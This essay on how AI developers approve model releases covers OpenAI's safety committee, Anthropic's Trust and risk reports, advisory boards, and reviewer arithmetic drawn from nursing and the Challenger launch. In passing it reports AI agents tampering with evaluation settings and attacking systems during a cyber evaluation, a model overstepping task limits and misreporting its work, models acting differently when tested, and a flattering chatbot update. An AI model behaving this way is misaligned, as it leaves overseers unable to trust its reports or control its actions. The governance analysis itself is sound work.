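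A board with a budget could investigate for itself, by commissioning an outside audit or paying people to attack the weapons filter. Without a budget, it has to rely on management's figures. Paying members secures their time but also gives them income they could lose. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

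### Why the leading developers rely on directors

Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a strong external board, because they would have to give up power to it. Directors already set the company's strategy, oversee its risks and can replace its senior executives, whereas an ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything. A company that gives safety decisions to directors doesn't need to create a new institution and persuade everyone to obey it. Directors also see confidential plans as part of their ordinary work, while an outside ethicist would have to negotiate for access.

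Some large AI developers have ethics boards, mainly internal ones. Microsoft had a committee called Aether to advise its leadership, and Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But neither appears in the paper as having binding power over releases.

Relying on directors is a problem because those of an ordinary company are supposed to look after its shareholders, who may want the launch. OpenAI changed this by putting a nonprofit in control of the business, and Anthropic by letting a trust with no financial stake elect most of its directors. These directors are not an ethics board in the usual sense, because they also have to worry about contracts, fundraising and hiring, while OpenAI's committee has a narrower job.

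### What OpenAI's committee can do

The committee that OpenAI (2024) first announced was much weaker. It made recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it, so he would have helped check decisions that he or his staff had made. In September 2024, OpenAI reconstituted the committee without him, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

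Its present powers come largely from a legal negotiation. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, but they agreed not to in return for a list of commitments.

Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within every risk limit that applies to it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power in nearly the same words. So the committee could have stopped GPT-6.2 if it thought the release unwise, even if the model had scored safely below every limit. OpenAI's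 Safety Advisory Group doesn't have this power, although it knows the test results far better.

The undertakings also require the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, and not shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule is remarkable for a company that may soon sell shares to the public, but it would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants a launch for the money can nearly always argue that it helps humanity.

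It is less clear whether every release has to wait for the committee. California's memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. That could mean the company can't release a model until the committee approves it, or only that the committee may step in, in which case a busy committee could miss a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the term covers an erotic chatbot or a companion chatbot for teenagers.

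The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring. Under it, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision. The later agreement with California presumably prevails, so an employee who relied on the framework would underestimate the committee's powers.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay to a model. He said that many other times, a model had been delayed while the committee waited for information it had requested before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is otherwise critical, calls this encouraging.

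His mention of a "final review" suggests that at least some models go to the committee before release. But he described requests that management accepted. If management always agrees to the committee's requests, the committee may be very powerful, or it may ask only for delays that management finds tolerable. He also did not explain in the testimony which models were late, for how long, or what the committee was worried about.

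OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 leaves the same uncertainty. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explains that the model fell short on staying within the limits of its task and on how it reported its work to users. The article does not mention the committee, which may have insisted on the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it.

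### Who sits on the committee, and what they get to know

Kolter, the committee chair, is a director of the Foundation but not of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on safety and security. This access is generous, but if management doesn't tell the company's directors about a problem, the undertaking doesn't require it to tell Kolter either, so he would have to know enough to ask.

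On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He seems very unlikely to approve a model just because its scores look fine. He also knows many of the people whose work he will be judging, which should help him understand it but may make it harder for him to refuse approval.

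Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Before he joined, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second. Christiano's appointment appears to meet Delaware's version of that requirement. California's version requires a "current" director, which he was not in 2025, but insisting on that would be pedantic. The other directors still sit on both boards. If the committee halted a profitable release and the company's board complained, the complaint would go to a Foundation board with mostly the same members.

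Time is another problem, because all the members are part-time and Christiano has kept a government job, in which he stays out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If the Foundation sees itself that way, it is unlikely to hire many people to check the company's work.

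The committee could hire analysts now. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement between the two. Five analysts with access to OpenAI's test data would cost very little compared with a frontier training run, and would probably help the committee more than any new formal powers.

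Such analysts might have looked for events like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on June 27, 2026, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and the attack followed. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. OpenAI has said the committee oversees the investigation into the incident, which is useful but comes after the attack.

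### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board and the Trust vote on a Risk Report only if the marginal risk argument plays a major role in it. Suppose four developers each have a model that could help someone build a weapon. Using this argument, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk because the other three have released theirs. All four models end up in public use, and no company thinks it made much difference. Executives who compete with those developers are the most likely to find this reasoning persuasive, so it makes sense to have someone further from the competition judge it.

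The rule depends on someone deciding that the argument's role is "major". A report might spend nine pages on safeguards and one paragraph on what competitors have released, and readers could disagree about whether the conclusion would hold without that paragraph. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy when its wording is unclear, and is also one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final. The board and the Trust can read the report afterwards, so they could at least object if they thought they should have had a vote.

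Anthropic's log of policy changes shows that since April 29, 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receive regular briefings. The power over reviewers is probably the most valuable. The factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors and got flattering reports. Anthropic still proposes its reviewers, but it can't choose a lenient one unless the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, agree.

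None of these powers can block a release, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait for an external review. The closest thing at Anthropic to the SSC's power to halt is a clarification of April 2, 2026, that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. The policy doesn't give the Trust the right to insist on a pause.

The Trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board, which gives directors a reason to take its concerns seriously. But replacing directors is slow and drastic, so it is poorly suited to a dispute about an imminent launch. Much like voters' power over a government, the Trust's power shapes behaviour over years and seldom stops a particular decision.

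The Trust might not keep its powers in a serious conflict. The board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, and Anthropic issued four versions of it between February and May 2026, so a power added to the policy could be removed within a year. Directors would hesitate, though, to take powers from the body that elects most of them. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the Trust in 2023. That protects the company from trustees who behave absurdly, but it also makes the Trust's powers less secure when its decisions cost stockholders a lot of money.

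The trustees also depend on Anthropic for most of what they know, and the people who brief them choose what to include. On paper, OpenAI's committee is the stronger check on a single release, while Anthropic's Trust has more influence over who governs the company.

### Three advisory boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019. It had eight members and planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down a week after announcing it, before it had advised on any product. Schuett and colleagues conclude from this that somebody with enough time and expertise, such as a separate formation committee, should choose the first members.

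Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that lasted much longer. Its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had eleven members and published two annual reports. In 2019 Axon followed its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras, so the board had real influence for a time. Then, in June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board about them, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

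Axon suspended the drone project at about the same time, amid wide public criticism, so the resignations may have helped. But by leaving, the nine members gave up any say over Axon's later plans. Later that year the company set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. The episode also shows how little an advisory board can do without a right to hear about plans before the company announces them.

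OpenAI's council is the most recent of the three, and it explicitly objected to a launch. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced specialists in psychology, child development and digital health who would advise on how ChatGPT affects people's minds. OpenAI made clear that their role was advisory, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Also in October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica for users whose age the company had verified.

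OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. They argued that AI erotica could cause unhealthy emotional dependence in users, and that minors would find ways around the age check. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might be building a "sexy suicide coach".

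OpenAI carried on with the work. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the company's software at one point mistook underage users for adults about 12% of the time. As far as anyone knows, the council had never seen a test result showing this, but it had predicted the problem from its knowledge of teenagers.

In March 2026, after two delays, OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who had pushed back. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, also summarising the Financial Times, reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, and that the feature was expected to do little for OpenAI's business. The council got the outcome it wanted,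 but two months after its unanimous objection and with help from people who had other reasons. If OpenAI had expected adult mode to earn billions, the same objection might have achieved nothing.

Still, the council pointed out a danger that OpenAI's formal safety process was not built to catch. The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that encourages loneliness or dependence could stay below all of the framework's thresholds, as the flattering GPT-4o update probably would have.

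### A separate board for internal deployment

All these bodies focus mostly on what the company will release to the public. A model can do damage before then, once employees and automated systems inside the company start using it, and customers and journalists aren't there to notice.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from Apollo Research, proposes that one team inside the company prepare the evidence for an internal deployment and a separate board decide whether to approve it. This would apply separation of duties to a stage that developers have often treated as private.

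At the imaginary company, the research team is about to release the candidate model to all staff. The team would tell the board what the model can do, which code and systems it could reach, and how the company would notice if it misbehaved. The board might approve the model for writing software but refuse it access to the systems that monitor other models. Nobody has promised customers anything yet, so a refusal at this stage causes comparatively little disruption.

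A board that approved how employees use a model would be difficult to run. Employees find new uses every day, and if each one needed approval, they would soon see the board as a nuisance and avoid it. The board would have to approve broad classes of use and rely on the team to report anything that fell outside them. Its members would also need to understand the company's internal systems, which limits the candidates to current and former employees.

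Such a board also might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and OpenAI might have argued that testing a model is different from deploying it. The important decisions were also made within ten days, between the warning on June 27 and the restart on July 7. A board would have been too slow to order the first pause, which is better left to whoever is on duty. But OpenAI could have asked the board to approve the restart, and somebody would then have had to explain in writing why the agents were no longer a danger.

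### Wider values, little time and no public mandate

A safety lead works among people who have spent months on a model and want others to use it. A good ethics board adds people from outside that group, who notice different things. For example, a council that included experts on children unanimously told OpenAI that children would get past its age check. Engineers could have predicted this too, but their job was to make the check work.

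Members who are independent of the business can also refuse a release more easily. The trustees at Anthropic have no shares that would fall if a model came out late, and Kolter doesn't sit on the board that has to raise money. But a committee that loses nothing from a delay may ask for too many delays, and the patients or programmers who would have benefited from the model have no seat on it. OpenAI's committee has shown little sign of this so far, and its chair has described two formal requests for delay.

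The lack of time seems a more pressing weakness, and it makes directors more dependent on management. A director who spends a day on a model relies on the documents that staff prepared for that day. Kolter's testimony suggests a partial remedy, because a director can ask for more data in five minutes, and the request can delay a launch until management replies. But directors need some idea of what is missing to ask a useful question, and outside assessors could provide it. For example, Transluce will send its complete findings to the SSC, so the committee will not have to rely only on OpenAI's account of its tests.

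Even with more time and better information, a board would have no public mandate, because the company or its existing directors choose the members and the people a release would affect have no vote. Google's council collapsed over who should be on it, and there was no accepted way to settle the dispute. At OpenAI, the closest thing to public representation is the Delaware attorney general, an elected official who by law represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to its commitments, but neither has a say over a particular model. California must also get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

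A committee without a mandate can at least report what it does. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The SSC could start by publishing how many models it reviewed each year, how many it delayed and why, leaving out sensitive details. The public knows about the two delays only because Musk sued the company and Kolter was called as a witness.

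## Do several approvals catch more errors than one?

A safety lead, an auditor and a board committee reviewing a release usually stop more unsafe versions together than one reviewer would alone, but the gain depends on how many of them must agree and whether they make the same mistakes. When hospitals tested a similar idea by having nurses check each other's work, the gain was smaller than expected from simple arithmetic.

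### An invented example with three reviewers

Suppose 1,000 candidate versions pass their tests at the imaginary company, but 100 of them (10%) are unsafe. Each reviewer approves 30% of the unsafe versions and refuses 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for AI releases. A single reviewer approves 30 unsafe versions and 810 safe ones, so 30 of 840 releases, or 3.6%, are unsafe.

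If the company adds two equally accurate reviewers, and one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the probability that all three miss the problem in an unsafe version is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Requiring all three to approve therefore reduces the unsafe share of releases to 0.4%. But each reviewer also refuses one in ten safe versions, so all three approve only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of them, and the company refuses the other 27%.

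Requiring two approvals out of three reduces both kinds of error compared with a single reviewer. An unsafe version gets out when all three reviewers approve it (2.7%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9%). The company therefore releases 21.6% of its unsafe versions, and they make up 2.4% of all releases. It refuses only 2.8% of its safe versions, because at least two reviewers have to be wrong about the same one.

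*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways of organising such decisions. In a hierarchy, every level must accept a project. In a polyarchy, any of several units can accept a project alone, so a project rejected by one unit may be accepted by another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones. The imaginary company would have a polyarchy if a product team could take a refused version to other reviewers until one agreed. About 66% of unsafe versions would then be released, and 6.8% of releases would be unsafe. Probably no company would write such a rule, but a team that can choose its reviewer, or resubmit until it gets a lenient one, has much the same freedom.

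Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees, which can require any level of agreement between these extremes. The best level depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, requiring three approvals instead of two stops about 19 more unsafe versions but also refuses about 219 more safe ones. So unanimity is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe version does at least 12 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That is easy to believe when the company publishes a model's weights, which it can't take back, but less so when it makes a small change to a hosted chatbot that staff can reverse overnight.

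### When all the reviewers see the same bad evidence

So far the reviewers have made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all read the same test report, and that the report is misleading for 20% of the unsafe versions, perhaps because the testing software silently dropped the runs in which the model misbehaved. All three reviewers then approve those versions.

For a fair comparison, each reviewer must still wrongly approve 30% of unsafe versions overall. Each therefore misses 12.5% of the unsafe versions with sound reports, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The probability that all three approve an unsafe version rises from 2.7% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%. Of the company's releases, 3.0% are then unsafe, only slightly fewer than the 3.6% with a single reviewer.

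| Approvals needed | Safe versions refused | Unsafe share of releases, separate mistakes | Unsafe share of releases, shared bad evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| One reviewer | 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Both of two | 19% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

When all the signers rely on the same flawed evidence, requiring a third signature instead of two slightly raises the share of released versions that are unsafe. A fourth would raise it to 3.3%, and ten would raise it to 6%. This happens because each extra signer refuses more of the safe versions, but no number of signers can catch the 20 unsafe ones with misleading reports. With two reviewers who use separate evidence, the unsafe share is only 1.2%. If the company can add either another signature or a second, independently run set of tests, it should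 add the tests.

Nobody knows whether 20% is realistic, but the leading developers' procedures rely heavily on shared documents. At Anthropic, everyone who must approve a Risk Report reads the same document, and at OpenAI both the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive depend on reports that staff compile. Outside assessors can help, whether or not they have a vote, because they collect some evidence of their own. However, an assessor who depends on the company for money may have reasons to overlook the same problems the company does.

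The problem can get worse when AI systems produce the evidence. One model might write the imaginary company's test questions, another might grade the candidate's answers, and a third might summarise the results. If the grading model marks dangerous but vaguely worded answers as harmless, the candidate's score of 52% is too low in every reviewer's copy. A grader closely related to the candidate may also miss a fault they share. Reviewers who each ask an AI assistant to look for problems get little extra protection if they all use the same assistant. A model might also tamper with the evidence, as agents at OpenAI did when they changed the settings of an evaluation.

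At least one reviewer should therefore read a random sample of the raw test transcripts without relying on an AI summary. The company could also have another developer's model regrade the answers, then review those where the grades differ. This would cost little, although models trained on much of the same text probably miss some of the same errors.

### Why unanimity can backfire

The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers vote according to what they found. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that jurors who must be unanimous have a reason to vote against their own evidence. A juror's vote can change the outcome only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A doubtful juror may reason that, in that case, the others have all seen signs of guilt and are probably right, and so vote to convict despite the doubts. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) explains Feddersen and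 Pesendorfer's work in plain language.

The same reasoning applies to the imaginary company's reviewers. Suppose a reviewer wants to refuse any version with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe, and finds a problem in the version under review. A reviewer deciding alone would find problems in 70 of the 100 unsafe versions and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so this version has a 44% chance of being unsafe and the reviewer refuses it.

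If all three must approve, a reviewer's refusal matters only when both colleagues have approved. If the colleagues voted honestly, they would both approve 9 of the unsafe versions and 729 of the safe ones. The reviewer would find a problem in about 6 of those 9 and 73 of those 729, so a version with such a problem has only an 8% chance of being unsafe. The reviewer therefore approves a version they would have refused if deciding alone. But if the colleagues reason in the same way, they also approve versions in which they found problems, so each reviewer is relying on approvals that don't reflect what the others found.

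When two approvals out of three are enough, a reviewer's vote matters only if the other two reviewers disagree with each other. If they do, and the reviewer has found a problem, the version has a 64% chance of being unsafe, so it makes sense for the reviewer to vote honestly and refuse approval.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory with groups of three or six people, some of whom could talk before voting. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted these individual votes well but the groups' decisions less accurately. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* objects that the simple models leave out communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial.

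That objection seems strong for AI releases, because reviewers can share their findings and a failure to agree can lead to more tests instead of a final refusal. Reviewers are also unlikely to calculate the odds of casting the deciding vote. The problem probably arises more often because they vaguely feel that the others would have spoken up if anything were seriously wrong.

### What nurses' double-checks achieve

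Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent double-check, each nurse checks the order, drug and dose without hearing the other's result. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, tested this method with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The researchers planted errors in simulated medication rounds and had the nurses work both alone and in pairs.

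One nurse checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently caught 77.7%. If each nurse missed about a third of the errors and their misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 11%, and the pair would have caught 89%. The second check therefore added about half the gain expected under that assumption, and double-checking took five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

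The results differed widely by experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two nurses' mistakes were independent. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

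Earlier studies had mixed results. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only one randomised trial on real patients, in which double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) identified thirteen studies, three of good quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking with fewer errors, and none of the thirteen measured whether it reduced harm to patients.

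The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, is more optimistic. Its *Independent Double Checks* cites studies in which a second check caught up to 95% of errors, though it recommends such checks only for selected high-risk tasks. It also lists simulation results from *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) that may explain some of the disagreement. In the simulation, 54% of single nurses and all of the pairs noticed when the drug came in the wrong vial, but only 9% of single nurses and 33% of the pairs noticed when the dose was wrong for the patient's weight. Similarly, a second approver of an AI model will probably notice that a test report is missing, but it is much harder to notice that a test measured the wrong thing.

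ISMP separates a person's own mistakes, such as miscalculating a dose, from errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label. A second person rarely makes the same miscalculation but often misreads the same label. This is another example of the problem of shared evidence, which arises even when the two people never speak to each other.

A trial with doctors had more encouraging results, and it may resemble a release decision more closely because the doctors judged whole cases. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, regular cross-checks between two emergency physicians significantly reduced adverse events, with most of the reduction in near misses.

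These studies suggest that a second reviewer is usually worth having for a risky release, if that reviewer is experienced and checks separately. They give little support for requiring a third or fourth signature on every update. People who review AI models have days rather than the minutes a nurse has, which should help them, but they are looking for faults that nobody has seen before, whereas a nurse knows what the right dose is.

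### How people behave when others are also checking

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the same difficulty in nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay recommending his article, summarises his three reasons: one fault can disable all the protections at once, people may shirk because they expect others to do the work, and an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

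The last reason, which a table of error rates can't capture, is that the engineers at the imaginary company may test their work less or propose a riskier version if they know that three reviewers will examine it. Suppose this raises the unsafe share of candidates from 10% to 20%. If two of the three reviewers must approve a release and their mistakes are independent, 5.3% of releases would then be unsafe, which is worse than the 3.6% with one reviewer and more careful engineers.

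Hospitals also show how a required signature can become a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for a medicine. They commonly did a "primed" check, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect. The researchers found this "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone approving the latest in a series of small chatbot updates could easily think the same.

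In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of fourteen studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague all led nurses to skip or weaken the second check. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work. A junior auditor who has to contradict a famous researcher just before a launch is in a similar position, and encouragement alone is unlikely to get the auditor to speak up.

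### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, although it had passed through four levels of approval. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that contractors first certified their own equipment in writing, and three levels of NASA management then reviewed it. The rubber seals in the booster rockets, called O-rings, were known to erode, but this problem did not appear in the certificates or anywhere else in the several inches of paper that the readiness reviews produced.

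NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, and its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had waived it six times in a row. The officials at the top two levels didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the night would be far colder than any conditions they had data on. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, asked for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". In a teleconference that evening, the engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

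Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer in private. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that a senior manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company rejoined the call and supported the launch, although its engineers still objected.

Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, decided not to pass the dispute up. So the people who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still opposed it. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

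The upper levels of approval could add very little, because everyone there relied on reports that left out the objection. Most of the paperwork on problems with the booster joint also wrongly listed it as having a backup, though NASA had classified it in 1982 as having none. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference. According to the Presidential Commission, Marshall's safety staff reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development, so they were not independent of the people they checked.

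The disaster shows what can go wrong when an organisation passes only conclusions upward. After the private meeting, a summary reading "Thiokol supports launch" would have been accurate, but it would have left out the most important fact of the evening, that Thiokol's own engineers had opposed the launch. This is a single case, and twenty-four shuttle missions had flown before it, so it can't show how often layered approvals fail.

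### Designing the vote

A company that wants several approvals should first decide which approvers are answering the same question. The two-of-three rule makes sense when three people all judge whether a risk is acceptable, but not when an auditor, a safety lead and an ethics board each judge something different. If the testers used the wrong checkpoint, a majority vote doesn't correct the mistake. Each of the three needs to be satisfied on its own question, though the company can ask for second opinions on any one question and go with the majority.

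Each reviewer should write down a provisional answer and the main reason for it before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise the second review isn't independent, just as a nurse's check of a syringe isn't independent if a colleague has already announced the dose. The reviewers should then talk, because someone who has found a real fault may be able to show it to the others. If a reviewer changes their mind, both answers should go to whoever decides. At Thiokol, that would have sent the engineers' original advice to NASA's top officials.

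The form should include specific questions, such as which checkpoint the testers used and how many runs they discarded. In one simulation that ISMP cites, nurses working from a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, compared with 80% when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity.

Asking reviewers one after another saves time, since the first refusal stops the process, but later reviewers see very few unsafe versions. In the example with separate mistakes, the first two reviewers would pass 738 versions to the third, of which only 9 are unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe version in 82 will find it hard to stay alert. The auditor should probably go first, because there is no point in judging a risk from unsound evidence, and the people who judge the risk should then work in parallel. When they meet, the most junior should speak first.

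When three reviewers approve releases by "a majority of those present", both of the others must agree if one is away, but a single signature is enough if two are away. The rule should instead fix the number of approvals and name the roles that must be filled, with a trained deputy for each.

A deadline keeps a slow reviewer from blocking a release indefinitely, but the company has to decide whether a missed deadline counts as approval. If it does, a reviewer who would normally approve 30% of unsafe versions but misses half the deadlines in effect approves 65% of them. For a promotion to wider use, a missed deadline should count as no approval, and the case should pass to the deputy. The clock should start only when the reviewer has all the evidence. Otherwise, a product team could use up the review time by sending the test report late.

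When two equally reliable reviewers disagree, the version in the example has about a 21% chance of being unsafe, twice that of an average candidate, so a tie is a reason to delay the release. Someone other than the person who proposed the launch should break the tie, using new evidence such as a repeat of the disputed test, because a third opinion on the same report may only repeat one of the first two.

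Rollbacks and new restrictions shouldn't have to wait for a vote. An update that closes a security hole but also makes the model more capable is a harder case. If the update is urgent, the company could let two reviewers approve it for a small group of users, with an approval that lapses after three days unless the full panel confirms it. A competitor's launch or a date promised to customers should not count as urgent.

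A company could test its own panel using the method of the nursing trial. It would plant a fault in each of twenty test reports a year, tell reviewers in advance that it does this, and withdraw each planted report before it can affect a release. If two reviewers each miss six of the twenty faults, and their mistakes are independent, about two faults should get past both. If five get past both, the second approval adds very little. The test can cover only the kinds of fault the company has already thought of.

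## What is written down about an approval, and who can check it?

Written records of a review let other people check it later, but most of these records stay inside the company. The public usually gets a system card, which is the developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, or a redacted risk report. These documents explain why the company thinks the risk is acceptable. The companies' own rules don't require the documents to state who approved the release, who objected, or when the approval expires.

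### From test results to a safety case

At OpenAI, the written record begins with the Capabilities Report. OpenAI wants it to include test scores and any observations that should change how people interpret them. At the imaginary company, staff might note that the candidate model refused to answer a tenth of the laboratory problems, so its score of 52% understates its ability.

The Safeguards Report, which covers models above a danger threshold, must list any notable limitations in its information. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads both reports and sends its recommendation and reasons to the executive who decides. The board's safety committee can ask for any of this material. Other employees can request a summary that omits the most sensitive parts, and everyone else must wait until the system card is published.

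A safety case is a structured argument for why a model is safe enough to release, which test results alone don't explain. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can find the weakest one. The imaginary company might claim that its model won't help a novice build a weapon, because the model knows too little and the filter stops most requests. If a critic shows that the model knows more than the company thought, the whole case depends on the filter.

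Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour widely and that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this claim, drawing on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the training of these particular models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, so the stronger conclusion presumably comes from combining them.

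That works only if the four arguments don't share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when tested could undermine several of them at once.

In an earlier report on sabotage, Anthropic said it chose the name "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had reached a level of risk fixed in advance. A company could therefore conclude in a risk report that the danger is too high, whereas a safety case is supposed to support a decision to go ahead.

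### What Anthropic's Risk Reports contain

The Responsible Scaling Policy requires a Risk Report to explain which dangers Anthropic assesses and how it chose them, what its models can do, and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic must also estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from competitors' models.

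Each report also covers decisions and safeguards since the previous one. Besides revisiting internal deployments, Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described. This can reveal what outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers one such case and reports that Anthropic discloses these cases partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

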